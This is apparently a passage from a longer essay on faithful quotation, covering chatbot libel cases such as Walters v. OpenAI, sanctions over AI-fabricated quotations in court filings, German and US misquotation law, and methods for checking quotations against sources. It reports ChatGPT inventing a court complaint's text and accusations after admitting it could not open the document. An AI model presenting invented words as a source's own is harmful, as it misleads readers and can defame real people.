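Chatbots often carry a notice that they can make mistakes. If such a notice worked like Bunzel's "my impression", no quotation in their answers would be presented as exact. A Georgia court came close to this position in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a libel case that began with a journalist's questions about a lawsuit.

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, was researching a suit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, against the attorney general of Washington State. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint that he pasted in. Riehl then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and could not read the page, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary. In that summary,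 the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. The real suit did not mention him.

Riehl asked ChatGPT for the passage about Walters, and then for the full text of the complaint. According to Browning's *Libel by Chatbot* (2026), ChatGPT supplied both, with invented allegations and the wrong case number. ChatGPT therefore fabricated quotations from a court document as well as giving a false summary.

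Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds, one of which was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of "actual facts". ChatGPT's replies had included statements that it could not open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. Riehl had seen it produce made-up information before, and OpenAI warned of errors in its terms of use and in a notice on the screen. Within about an hour and a half he had established that the accusation was false. The other two grounds, the lack of evidence that OpenAI was at fault and Walters's admission that he had suffered no damage, did not depend on what readers believe.

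The phrase "in Riehl's position" matters because Riehl already had a copy of the complaint. Browning objects that the usual test concerns a reasonable reader, who might know nothing about the lawsuit and might well believe the answer. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, treats the case as too weak to teach much, but with one implication that could reach far beyond it: if disclaimers are enough to defeat a libel claim, suits over chatbots' inventions are finished. The media-law blog Inforrm suggested in July 2026 that courts may give such warnings less weight as people come to trust AI and stop checking its answers.

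The ruling also combines two kinds of warning that affect readers differently. If a chatbot prints a message that it cannot open a document and then prints an extract from it, an attentive reader has good reason to think the extract is not genuine. But OpenAI's on-screen notice that "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" applies equally to every sentence ChatGPT writes, so it doesn't help the reader tell a quotation from a paraphrase. It makes the reader less confident that a quotation is accurate, but the quotation marks still indicate that the words are the source's own.

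Cason wrote that a reasonable user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". A user verifies a quotation by searching the source for those words, because quotation marks mean that the words appear there. If the search fails, the quotation is false, regardless of the notice at the bottom of the screen.

Copying a chatbot's text also separates it from the chatbot's warning. AEI (2025), a think tank in Washington, considered what would happen if a journalist copied a chatbot's false statement into a newspaper article. The person harmed would have a poor chance of winning a case against the AI company but a better chance against the newspaper. The article's readers would not have seen the chatbot's warning and would judge the quotation by the newspaper's reputation.

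No later ruling has settled the matter. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused in July 2026 to dismiss a Delaware suit by an activist who alleged that Google's AI tools had accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google mentioned a disclaimer, but it argued for dismissal only on damages, publication and actual malice, and it assumed for the motion that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck also alleged that someone had told him they believed, because of a Google tool, that he took part in the 6 January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. The judge had to accept his factual allegations at this stage, but if he can prove that one, it will be evidence that people believe such answers.

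The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two further lawsuits alleging that AI summaries exaggerated accusations in published documents. These cases could test the reasoning in *Walters* more directly, since a reader has less reason for suspicion when an AI summarizes a real document than when a chatbot admits it cannot open the file.

A general disclaimer should not affect whether a quotation is judged faithful. Otherwise a developer could excuse every misquotation with a single line of small print. A warning next to the quotation should be taken into account if it tells the reader not to rely on its wording.

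### Showing the reader a change

Writers can alter a quotation if they mark the changes. An ellipsis shows a cut, and square brackets enclose an inserted word or a changed letter. Writers add "[sic]" after an apparent mistake that comes from the source, and "emphasis added" when they have italicized words themselves. Readers can still expect every word outside the brackets to be the source's own.

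When the U.S. Supreme Court borrowed a phrase from an earlier case in its *Masson* opinion, it printed "represen[t]" to show that it had changed the end of the verb. It also tidied Masson's speech. On the tape, Malcolm asks how he came to add an offensive remark to a lecture, and he answers, "That it was, was true." The opinion later quotes this as "[because] it was true". The brackets show that the Court supplied "because", but nothing marks the removal of the repeated "was". The change is harmless, and the full transcript appears earlier in the opinion.

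Bird made a slip of the same kind in *Baker*. She first quoted Bunzel as writing that "[m]ore and more parents, apparently, are relinquishing" their role in sex education. When she repeated the sentence several pages later, she left out "apparently" without an ellipsis. The word was relevant because her ruling depended partly on how cautiously Bunzel had phrased his claims, although omitting it did not help her argument. Readers can check the quotation against the whole column, which she reprinted in a footnote.

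Courts often quote courts that were quoting other courts, and the resulting sentence can be full of brackets, ellipses and nested quotation marks. In 2017 the American lawyer Jack Metzler proposed adding "(cleaned up)" after the citation in such cases. It tells readers that the writer has removed these marks, along with internal citations and footnote numbers, and may have changed capital letters. A brief quoting the passage from *Masson* could then print "represent" without the brackets. This saves space, but readers can no longer see where the changes are and have to trust that the writer made only changes of this kind. "(Cleaned up)" does not permit rewording, so a model that adds it after smoothing a judge's sentence makes an altered quotation look properly marked.

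News agencies are stricter about speech than libel law is. The Associated Press has reversed its old advice on grammar, and its stylebook now tells reporters never to alter a quotation. They may, with great caution, use an ellipsis to remove a slip of the tongue, and they should paraphrase a remark that is too garbled to quote. The Reuters handbook calls quotations "sacrosanct" but lets journalists delete a redundant word or clause if the sense stays the same. Reuters reporters may therefore make small cuts that Associated Press reporters would have to mark. Neither agency lets journalists replace a speaker's words with better ones.

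### Germany's duty to mark an interpretation

Eleven years before *Masson*, Germany's highest court considered how freely a writer may interpret a source. In November 1974 terrorists murdered the president of Berlin's Court of Appeal. After a television report on the state funeral, a commentator blamed intellectuals for preparing the ground for violence and quoted only one by name, the novelist Heinrich Böll. The commentator said Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap", had seen in it only "residues of rotting power, defended with ratlike rage", and had accused it of pursuing terrorists "in a merciless hunt".

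Viewers could not see quotation marks, but they understood the phrases as Böll's because the commentator introduced them with words such as "called" and "said". People listening to a voice assistant read an answer aloud would also rely on such words to recognize a quotation.

Böll sued, and an appeals court awarded him 40,000 marks. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the award in 1978. It accepted that critics must quote accurately, but ruled that a quotation of an ambiguous statement is accurate if it matches a defensible interpretation by an average reader or listener. By that standard, the quotations about rotting power and the merciless hunt were acceptable. The court found that Böll had not called the state a dungheap, but thought that this misquotation added nothing to the harm done by the other two quotations.

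The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Böll-decision* (1980) set that judgment aside. The judges held that the constitutional right to freedom of opinion does not protect misquotation, and that a critic who interprets an ambiguous statement must make clear that the interpretation is his own. A quotation used in criticism is a particularly sharp weapon because listeners treat it as a fact, and it makes the person quoted appear to testify against himself. The judges saw no undue burden in quoting correctly. They thought the commentator could have marked his interpretation "without effort or loss of time".

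The German judges rejected the test of defensible interpretation, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the test of rational interpretation, but for different reasons. *Masson* rests on libel law and its concern with reputation. The German court relied on the general right of personality, which includes a right to one's own views and to some control over how others present them. It objected that the lower court's test let an imagined average listener, rather than Böll, decide how his views could be presented. The American justices, by contrast, used a reasonable reader's understanding to decide both what a quotation conveys and whether a change of wording matters.

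The German court spoke of misquotations that adversely affect the person's rights, so its rule does not make every misplaced word unlawful. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider, among other things, whether the interference was serious enough to justify damages. The court's practical advice suits language models well. A model that is unsure what an author meant can write "I read this as a criticism of the press" and quote the ambiguous sentence exactly, so that readers can check the interpretation against the original words.

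### Where any unmarked change is a fault

Some readers need the exact words, so a quotation that changes them is defective even if it keeps the meaning. Judges are the clearest example. Lawyers argue over single words in statutes and precedents, and a court that adopts a sentence from a brief may turn it into law. California's rules of professional conduct forbid lawyers from knowingly misquoting a statute, decision or other authority to a court, with no exception for misquotations that state the law correctly.

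In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known early case of sanctions over AI in court, the court punished two New York lawyers who had cited cases that did not exist. False quotations from real cases are harder to notice, because a search will find the case. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 over an opening brief in which nearly all the quotations from earlier decisions were fabricated, although most of the decisions were real. He had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve the prose, and filed the result without reading it through. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every authority they cite, whether it comes from AI or anywhere else. It refused to award the opposing side legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers had not noticed the fabrications.

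In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), Michael Wilner, a retired judge supervising a dispute over evidence, received a brief that cited nonexistent cases and attributed false quotations to real ones. He wrote that its authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him until he looked them up. He ordered the two law firms responsible to pay about $31,000. He traced the fault to an outline that one lawyer had prepared with AI and passed to colleagues without telling them where it came from. The lawyers had presented words as a court's own without checking that the court had written them, and the ruling did not depend on whether those words stated the law correctly.

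With scripture, the promise includes the wording of a particular translation. The King James Bible has "Thou shalt not kill" where the New International Version has "You shall not murder". The choice of verb matters to readers who argue about war or capital punishment, and those who know a passage by heart will notice any change. A model that has learned several translations may blend them into a verse that appears in none. Even if that verse is a fair translation of the Hebrew, quoting it as the King James text would be wrong.

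In clinical guidance, ordinary words can have technical meanings. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence generally uses "offer" for treatments it strongly recommends and "consider" when the evidence of benefit is less certain. A model that changes "consider" to "offer" to make a sentence more direct has strengthened the recommendation, and few people outside medicine would notice. Since a writer may not know which words have technical meanings, it is safest not to change any quoted word without marking the change.

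Quotations from research interviews are data. Suppose a patient tells a researcher, "I guess I was sort of fine with it," and the published quotation reads, "I was fine with it." A newspaper reader might accept the tidier version, but anyone studying how patients consent to treatment has lost the evidence of reluctance. Researchers do remove hesitations when they transcribe speech, and good practice is to state the rule they followed. This statement marks the changes for the whole set of interviews, because it tells readers what was removed, though not where.

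The table below gives a starting point for each setting. A stricter promise in the text, such as a claim that every quotation is word for word, overrides the table.

| Setting | Promise made | Tolerated change |
|---|---|---|
| Satire, criticism or fiction that is plainly invented | None about anyone's actual words | Any, while readers can tell that it is invented |
| Dialogue that the writer says comes from memory | The substance, as the writer remembers it | Rewording that keeps the substance |
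| News report of speech | Nearly the exact words | Trivial slips, if the publisher's rules allow it; otherwise marked changes only |
| Chatbot's answer quoting a written source | The source's exact words | Marked changes only |
| Translated quotation | An accurate rendering of the original | The translator's choice of words, if readers know it is a translation |
| Court filing | The exact words of the cited authority | Marked changes, including "(cleaned up)" for punctuation and citations |
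| Scripture | The exact words of the named version | Marked changes only |
| Clinical guidance | The exact words of the cited edition | Marked changes only |
| Research interview | The participant's words as transcribed | Marked changes and those covered by the study's stated transcription rules |

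## Matching the quoted words against the source

A program can test whether a quotation is verbatim by searching the source for the quoted words. This search, called a verbatim match, requires no judgement about meaning, so the program can run it on every quotation in a document. The result still depends on which differences the program ignores and whether it has the right source text.

### From quotation marks to a list of differences

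The check has six steps.

1. Extract every quoted span, with the speaker and source that the text gives for it. Leave out scare quotes and imagined dialogue.
2. Find the cited source and save a dated copy.
3. Normalise both texts, for instance by turning curly quotation marks into straight ones, and keep a record of where each word stood in the original.
4. Search the source for the span.
5. If the search fails, align the span with the passage that resembles it most.
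6. Record every difference in the original spelling and punctuation, along with the surrounding passage.

Quotations can be hard to extract from a model's answer. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which programs had to find quotations from the Quran and from hadiths (reports of Muhammad's sayings and deeds) in language models' Arabic answers. The best entry used a language model and scored 90% on a measure that penalises both missed text and text wrongly marked as quotation. An entry that the organisers class as rule-based scored 67%.

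The program should also allow for some conventions of print. If "she said" interrupts a quotation, the program should find both halves and check that nothing is missing between them. It should ignore final punctuation, because American printers put a comma inside the closing marks even when the source has none. An insertion in square brackets can stand for whatever it replaced, so "represen[t]" should match "representing".

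In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a method for aligning two texts, which they designed for scoring speech recognition. Their program looks for runs of at least two consecutive words that both texts share, because a single shared word such as "the" is often a coincidence. It keeps the set of runs that covers the most words in the same order, then searches again between them. The remaining words form gaps, each pairing the source's wording with the other text's. If the texts share no run of two words, the program matches single words instead. ChatGPT's "stupid trade war" shares only "stupid" with what Justin Trudeau said, so the program matches that word and pairs "trade war" with his "thing to do".

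### Exact, normalised and elided matches

A quotation is an exact match if it appears in the source character for character. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that quote clinical guidelines, also accepts two looser kinds of match. A normalised match is one found after a program simplifies both texts in the same way. The study's program ignores case, standardises special characters, quotation marks and dashes, reduces each run of spaces or line breaks to one space, and removes reference numbers, bullets and table markup. In an elided match, the quotation contains an ellipsis, and the pieces it separates all appear in the source in the same order.

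Their rule for quotations with ellipses ignores any piece shorter than ten characters, as long as two longer ones remain. A model could therefore insert "... not ..." between two genuine pieces and the quotation would still pass. Checking every piece, however short, would be safer. It also helps to measure the distance between pieces. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for assessing the originality of research papers, halves a quotation's score if more than 300 words or punctuation marks separate one matching piece from the next.

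Models also make cuts without showing them. In *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a model answering questions about Canadian statutes often joined the opening words of a provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text between. A simple search would have reported these quotations as fabricated, so the researchers added a grade called "assembled" for quotations whose pieces all occur somewhere in the statute. Their definition does not mention ellipses or the order of the pieces. An assembled quotation may state the law correctly, but without an ellipsis it is an altered quotation, and a checker should report it separately from an elided match.

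Each normalisation removes harmless differences between the quotation and the source, but it can also hide a change that matters. Several entries below concern Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number.

| Normalisation | What it forgives | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring case | A capital letter at the start of a sentence | "The deal protects US" changed to "The deal protects us" |
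| Canonical Unicode form | "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus an accent | Almost nothing |
| Compatibility Unicode form | Joined letters such as "ﬁ", and the wide letters used in Chinese text | "10²" changed to "102" |
| Reducing whitespace to single spaces | Line breaks and double spaces | A paragraph break between two separate statements |
| Removing all whitespace | Stray spaces in languages that do not separate words | "now here" changed to "nowhere" |
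| Removing punctuation | Differences in house style | "The minister, said the auditor, lied" changed to "The minister said the auditor lied" |
| Straightening curly quotation marks | Differences in typography | Almost nothing, unless the program deletes the marks and loses the source's scare quotes |

Punctuation can greatly affect match rates. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, checked whether models had copied parents' words exactly from interview transcripts. Ignoring punctuation as well as spaces raised the share of GPT-5.4's quotations that passed from 46.9% to 59.4%. Match rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both normalised the text the same way.

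The right choice also depends on the language. Arabic writes short vowels as marks above or below letters, and a wrong mark can change the meaning of a verse. Mubarak and colleagues therefore counted incorrect marks as errors, though they removed a few default marks before scoring corrections. A careful program tries an exact match first, then applies one normalisation at a time and records which ones the quotation needed to match.

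### How far a quotation is from its source

The usual measure of a near miss is word-level edit distance, the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Suppose the source passage has m words and the quotation has n. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of the source and the first j words of the quotation. Then:

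D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j

D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

Here c is 0 if source word i and quoted word j are the same, and 1 otherwise. The program fills in a table of D(i, j), and the last entry, D(m, n), is the distance. Dividing it by m gives the word error rate, the standard measure in speech recognition. To find a quotation inside a long document, the program instead sets D(i, 0) to 0 for every i and takes the smallest D(i, n), so that the text before and after the quotation does not add to the distance.

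A second measure is the share of quoted words found in the source:

C = L / n

L is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between.

Two invented examples show how these measures work. In the first, a hospital manager says, "The hospital will not close its emergency department this winter, whatever the council decides about the city's budget in January." A model quotes the sentence without "not". In the second, the manager says, "We cannot afford to hire more nurses this year," and the model quotes this as "There is no money for extra nurses until January."

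| | "Not" dropped | Fully reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Words in source | 20 | 9 |
| Edit distance | 1 | 8 |
| Word error rate | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Share of quoted words found | 19/19 = 100% | 1/9 = 11% |
| Meaning | Reversed | Much the same |

The share of quoted words found in the source is 100% in the first pair because the error was an omitted word, and the measure counts only words that appear in the quotation. In the second pair, only "nurses" matches the source.

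Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, give three incorrect transcriptions of "I was at home": "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home". Each has one error relative to the four-word original, so all three have a word error rate of 25%. In a police interview, "I was home" would hardly matter, but the other two could mislead an investigation.

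No cut-off can fix this, because a limit loose enough to accept the sentence about nurses would also accept the one in which the emergency department closes. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) shows how a poorly chosen score can also reject accurate quotations. Its program compares a quotation with a whole passage and labels any similarity of 0.8 or more "exact". The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. A perfect 100-character quotation from a 900-character passage can therefore score at most 200/1,000, or 0.2, and the program labels it "inaccurate". But if the passage consisted only of the manager's first sentence, the version without "not" would score about 0.98 and count as exact.

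Measures that ignore word order can also miss a change in meaning. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, so "The council sued the contractor" and "The contractor sued the council" have a similarity of 1. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) use this measure to repair quotations that are a few words off. They replace a quotation with the closest source passage if the similarity is at least 0.7. The hospital quotation scores 17/18, or 0.94, so their method would restore the missing "not". An evaluator should record the error before repairing it, because the model may have based the rest of its answer on the wrong version.

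If an exact search of the right text fails, the quotation is not verbatim, and the alignment shows which words differ but not whether the difference matters. A low score also cannot distinguish an altered quotation from a fabricated one, since an invented remark about nurses could easily share one word in nine with something the manager said. A successful match does not prove that the quotation is faithful, because the writer may have taken the words out of context or credited them to the wrong speaker.

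### Why a model should not do the word check

Lawyers can buy tools that check quotations. Thomson Reuters' *Quick Check brings more AI firepower to your workflow* describes one that marks omissions, additions and other changes in redline style. According to CFOtech Australia, a rival tool, RealityCheck, looks up citations in databases but uses AI models to assess whether a quotation appears in the court's opinion.

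Models can be bad at checking a quotation against its source even when they are given the page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real legal citations, changed only the page number, and asked models whether the new page supported the writer's claim. Most of these test cases contained a direct quotation. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a case with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. In one case, the writer quoted a passage about how statements "must be analyzed in context", but the page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a sentence that was not on the page.

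A substring search would have flagged that quotation. Verma also prompted the models to check for the quoted words. They then caught more of the wrong pages, but every model also rejected more valid citations. It makes sense to use a model to pick out quotations and their speakers, and a string search to compare the words.

Models are more useful when someone first has to track down the source. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson let GPT-5 search legal databases and the web, and it caught 82.6% of the misquotations in their test set. It also found an error in a human-written brief, which quoted "jurisdiction over all civil proceedings" where the original had "of" instead of "over". But it caught only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers, because free databases often leave out the official pagination.

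### Which text counts as the source

A quotation can match one edition and fail against another. The checker should use the edition that the writer cites or, if the writer names none, the one that was current at the time. Web pages can change without notice, so an archived copy from the right date may be the only fair comparison. Courts also correct opinions after releasing them, and copies of a judgment can differ. Liu and colleagues argue that free access to official versions would help both people and programs. At present, a checker may have no access to the official version. LawNext's *Clearbrief launches cite check report* (2025) explains that users of the checking tool Clearbrief must upload any case available only in a closed database.

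Quotations are easier to check when the source has a standard text. Mubarak and colleagues ran a competition in which the best program at judging whether quotations were correct reached 91% on the Quran and 87% on the hadiths, which fill several larger and more varied collections. Supplying the correct wording was much harder. The best program got 68.2% of its corrections right, while declaring every error impossible to correct would have scored 67.5%.

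The searchable text of a scanned book comes from software that recognises letters in an image, which may read "modern" as "modem". A faithful quotation from the printed page then fails the match, while one copied from the faulty text passes. If a difference looks like a recognition error, someone has to check the image.

An English quotation from a German speech will not match the German text. If the writer used a published translation, the program can search that. Otherwise a bilingual person or model has to compare the quotation with the original, and a string search can only confirm any German words that the writer includes alongside the English.

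Recorded speech is riskier to quote, because a machine transcript looks reliable even when it contains errors. Harrington and colleagues ran a version of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on clear recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, then corrected the output by ear. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts, and most of the substituted words changed the meaning. For example, "any sort of music or radio" became "any sort of music already". The researchers could not make out 69 passages. The software supplied words for 57 of these and skipped the other 12 without marking the gaps.

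If each word in a transcript had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 88% of 20-word quotations from it would contain an error (1 − 0.9²⁰). Errors probably cluster, which would make the true share lower, but still too high for the transcript to serve as the reference. A program that relies on it will reject accurate quotations and approve inaccurate ones copied from it. The checker should listen to the recording before reading the transcript, because seeing a transcript can influence what people hear, as Harrington and colleagues warn. Sometimes there is no recording. A match between Janet Malcolm's article and her typed notes, for instance, would have shown only that she copied the notes correctly.

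Sometimes a quotation is missing from the cited document but appears in another. The citation may be wrong, in which case the words are verbatim and the reference needs correcting. The second document may also be quoting somebody else, so the checker should trace the words to the speaker's own text or recording. A web search can't replace this step, because false quotations get repeated. For example, a search for the sentences that Ars Technica invented will find them in articles about the retraction.

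When a model quotes from memory and names no source, the checker has to find one. Searching for short runs of words helps. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in fiction, checks quotations by looking for four-word fragments in the King James Bible. A matching fragment locates the passage, but the checker still has to compare the whole quotation, since an error may lie outside those four words. *Automatic Detection of Complex Quotation Patterns in Aggadic Literature* (2025), on biblical quotations in rabbinic texts, deals with quotations so broken up that no single piece is long enough to identify the verse. Its program combines the evidence from nearby pieces that point to the same verse.

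If the program finds no match, what that shows depends on where it searched. A failed search of a complete King James text shows that the verse is not in that version. A failed search of the open web shows much less, because many books and archives are not online and some sites block programs. For example, an automated checker blocked from Scott Shambaugh's blog might fail to find a sentence he wrote there. The checker should label such a quotation "source not found" and use "fabricated" only when it has searched the right text.

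## Judging whether changed words changed the meaning

After a checker has aligned a quotation with its source and listed the differences, someone has to decide whether they matter. In the *Masson* opinion, the justices did this by comparing each disputed passage with the closest statement Jeffrey Masson had made on Janet Malcolm's tapes. Five of the six passages involve changed words rather than a cut.

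### Five passages from the profile of Masson

| Subject | Malcolm's version | Masson on tape | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| How two senior colleagues saw him | "like an intellectual gigolo" | "a private asset but a public liability" | A jury could find the change material |
| His plans for the Freud house | "a place of sex, women, fun" | "Freud's library alone is priceless"; at another point, "We'd have great parties there" | A closer question, but one for a jury |
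| Why he changed his middle name | "it sounded better" | He "just liked it"; it was also "a return to the roots" | Not material |
| Why he called psychoanalysis sterile in a lecture | "I don't know why I put it in." | "I really do believe psychoanalysis is entirely sterile." | A jury could find the change material |
| What other analysts will say about him | "after Freud, he's the greatest analyst who ever lived" | "I hold a position that no other analyst holds" | A jury could find the change material |

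The justices decided only that a jury could find these changes material, and the 1994 jury was not persuaded that three of the quotations were false. The rulings still help in comparing two wordings, because they show which differences the justices thought large enough to argue about.

The courts argued most over "intellectual gigolo". In Malcolm's version, Masson explains the phrase by saying of a gigolo that "you don't take him out in public". That is close to calling him a private asset and a public liability. The appeals court's majority thought the phrase meant only that Masson's views entertained his colleagues in private and embarrassed them in public. Kozinski, dissenting, replied that the majority had chosen the dictionary's mildest meaning of "gigolo", a professional escort, when the more common one is a man whom a woman supports as her lover. Malcolm had testified that to her the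 word suggested "selling your sexual favors".

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Kozinski that "intellectual gigolo" means someone who gives up intellectual integrity for money or other gain. On the tape, Masson says his colleagues thought him "much too junior" to be seen with, which is not a comment on his honesty. The published explanation keeps part of his meaning, but the word "gigolo" adds an accusation.

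The appeals court gave two other reasons for dismissing the complaint about this passage. First, it said the passage reported what Masson's colleagues thought of him, not what he thought of himself. The justices accepted that reading but said that admitting respected senior colleagues held this opinion could hurt him as much as holding it himself. Second, the appeals court said Malcolm had quoted so many bombastic remarks that one more did little extra harm. The justices refused to treat this as a First Amendment rule, because the amount of extra harm has no bearing on whether a writer knowingly published a falsehood. Likewise, a false quotation is still unfaithful when the genuine ones around it are just as unflattering.

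"Sex, women, fun" was closer because Masson had talked about parties. He told Malcolm that he and a London analyst were going to "pass women on to each other" and have a great time when he lived in the Freud house. The transcript records him laughing as he said it. The justices noted that the remark about women might not refer to the house at all, and they could not rule that these comments meant the same as a plan to make the house a place of sex. Malcolm's version keeps his interest in scholarship by having him say that the house would also have been a scholarly centre, but it presents a joke about what two friends might do as a policy for Freud's library.

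The appeals court had defended this quotation by citing a separate conversation in which Masson claimed to have slept with more than 1,000 women. Kozinski warned that if writers may invent quotations to fit their view of a speaker's character, they can make the speaker say anything. A language model quoting from memory can similarly produce words that fit the speaker but that the speaker never said.

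Only the quotation "it sounded better" did not raise a question for a jury. Masson had explained at length that his grandfather dropped the name Moussaieff in France to hide that he was Jewish. Masson took it back as his surname, but his wife objected that nobody could spell or pronounce it, so he made it his middle name. The justices saw no material difference between "it sounded better" and his remark that he "just liked" the name. Readers still learned that he had adopted an abandoned family name.

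This is the right result in a libel case, because liking the sound of a name doesn't harm a man's reputation. It is less convincing as a judgement about meaning, because Masson gave several reasons and Malcolm's version keeps only his liking for the sound of the name. Someone reading the profile to learn what he felt about his Jewish family would get the wrong idea.

The lecture passage shows how a shared word can make two statements look more alike than they are. Masson had ended his paper by calling psychoanalysis sterile. In Malcolm's version, he dismisses the remark as "totally gratuitous" and cannot explain why he included it. On the tape, he calls it a "gratuitously offensive" way to end a paper, but he is admitting that he was rude to an audience of analysts. When Malcolm asks why he included the remark, he answers that it was true. The justices found the difference material and thought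 it could conceivably injure a scholar's reputation. Readers will wonder whether a scholar believes his own work if he cannot explain why he said something, whereas he may offend people simply by saying what he believes.

In the fifth passage, Masson predicts that analysts will "crawl" when his book becomes a best-seller and will rank him second only to Freud. On tape he expected nearly the opposite, that no analyst in the country would "say a single word in favor of it". Both versions include the sentence "analysis stands or falls with me now". Malcolm told him on tape that this was grandiose, and her article leaves out his answer that it had nothing to do with him, only with "the things I discovered".

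The appeals court had reasoned that the quotation reflected the substance of Masson's opinion of himself. Kozinski called this rationale "explosive" because it would let a reporter attribute any boast to anyone who had ever boasted. The U.S. Supreme Court found neither the substance of the quotation nor its "arrogant and unprofessional tone" in any taped statement.

The justices themselves describe this passage a little carelessly in their opinion. They write that Masson proclaimed himself the greatest analyst who ever lived, but even in Malcolm's version, he predicts that other people will call him the greatest after Freud.

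### Signs of a material change

The opinion gives a reason for each ruling but no checklist. The reasons suggest four questions to ask about a reworded quotation:

- Does it give the speaker a trait or attitude that the source does not show? "Gigolo" makes Masson's opinions sound as if they were for sale.
- Does it remove or replace the speaker's reason? Masson said he called psychoanalysis sterile because it was true, and the article has him unable to say why.
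- Does it change the tone? The remarks about crawling analysts are more arrogant than anything on the tapes.
- Would readers still get the gist? If so, the change is probably harmless, as the justices thought it was with Masson's middle name.

Tone belongs on this list because readers treat a quotation as evidence about the speaker as well as the subject, which is why the justices counted "the manner or fact of expression" as part of the meaning. Kozinski explained that if Malcolm writes that Masson thinks he is the greatest analyst who ever lived, readers discount it as her opinion, but if Masson says it himself, they conclude that he is conceited and that he brags. Kirkus Reviews said that Masson came across as vain and ruthless "largely through his own words".

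In libel cases, judges consider only changes that make a person look worse, but changes that make a person look better can also mislead readers. Suppose a mayor says of her finance department, "Those clowns lost the money again," and a chatbot quotes her as saying, "The department has once more mislaid the funds." The mayor has no reason to sue, but the misquotation hides her contempt for her own officials, which may be the most newsworthy part of the remark. Anyone judging accuracy should count flattering changes as well as damaging ones.

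How much tone matters also depends on what the reader wants from the quotation. Someone who wants to know when a bridge will reopen needs the date the engineer gave, but not her tone. If the story is about her quarrel with the contractor, her tone may be what matters most.

### How later courts treated reworded quotations

The four questions fit *Masson*, but they come from the same rulings. Later cases test them better.

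In 1996 the Detroit Free Press quoted Collins, a member of Congress running for re-election, as saying about white people, "I love the individuals, but I hate the race." On the tape she had said "I don't like the race". The newspaper retracted the quotation after she lost the primary and admitted it had "clearly made a mistake". She sued, and the trial judge let the case proceed because the word "hate" could have a major effect on readers, particularly in Detroit.

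In *Collins v. Detroit Free Press, Inc* (2001), the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that decision, finding no material difference between the two versions. We could not have confidently predicted this from the four questions. "Hate" expresses a more hostile attitude in a harsher tone, which supports the trial judge. But the gist was similar, and the appeal judges had good evidence that readers would understand it. Immediately after the misquotation, the article quoted Collins as saying "I don't like the race, I like the individuals", so readers also saw her milder wording. The judges also found that she used "hate" and "don't like" interchangeably during the interview. Her news release had said that she "hated" the sins committed by the white race, although hating people's sins is not the same as hating the people.

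The judges also made a weaker argument, pointing to other harsh remarks that Collins did not dispute, including one that God would have to burn racism out of white people. The rest of an interview can help to show what a speaker means by a word. But excusing invented strong language because the speaker used strong language elsewhere comes close to the reasoning about boasts that Kozinski rejected.

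A similarly small change in wording figured in a successful libel case in Massachusetts. In February 2002 the Boston Herald reported that a judge, Ernest Murphy, had said of a 14-year-old rape victim: "She got raped. Tell her to get over it." David Crowley, a prosecutor who said he had heard the remark, testified that Murphy did not say "tell her" and might have said that she "needs to" or "has to" get over it. The jury found for Murphy. *Murphy v. Boston Herald, Inc* (Greaney, 2007) upheld the judgment, which the trial judge had reduced slightly to $2.01 million.

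The questions about trait and tone both suggest that this change was material. "Tell her to get over it" is a brush-off for somebody to pass on to the girl. "She has to get over it" could express concern about the rest of her life. But the second version is not necessarily kind. In *A libel case is dropped*, the media commentator Dan Kennedy quotes a New York Times report that called it "a compassionate statement" and criticises the report as misleading. Crowley first recalled words to the effect of "You're [fourteen]; you've been raped. Get over it," though he said Murphy had spoken in a conversational tone.

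The verdict is also poor evidence about the wording alone, because the newspaper had changed the setting. Its reporter, David Wedge, wrote that Murphy made the remark when prosecutors confronted him over lenient sentences. Wedge admitted before the trial that he had no source for the confrontation, and he could not identify one for his claim that Murphy had "heartlessly demeaned victims". A remark that might sound clumsy in ordinary conversation sounds cruel as a retort to prosecutors pleading for a victim. Greaney found overwhelming evidence that the statements were false and defamatory, but the jurors had judged the quotation as part of a larger false story.

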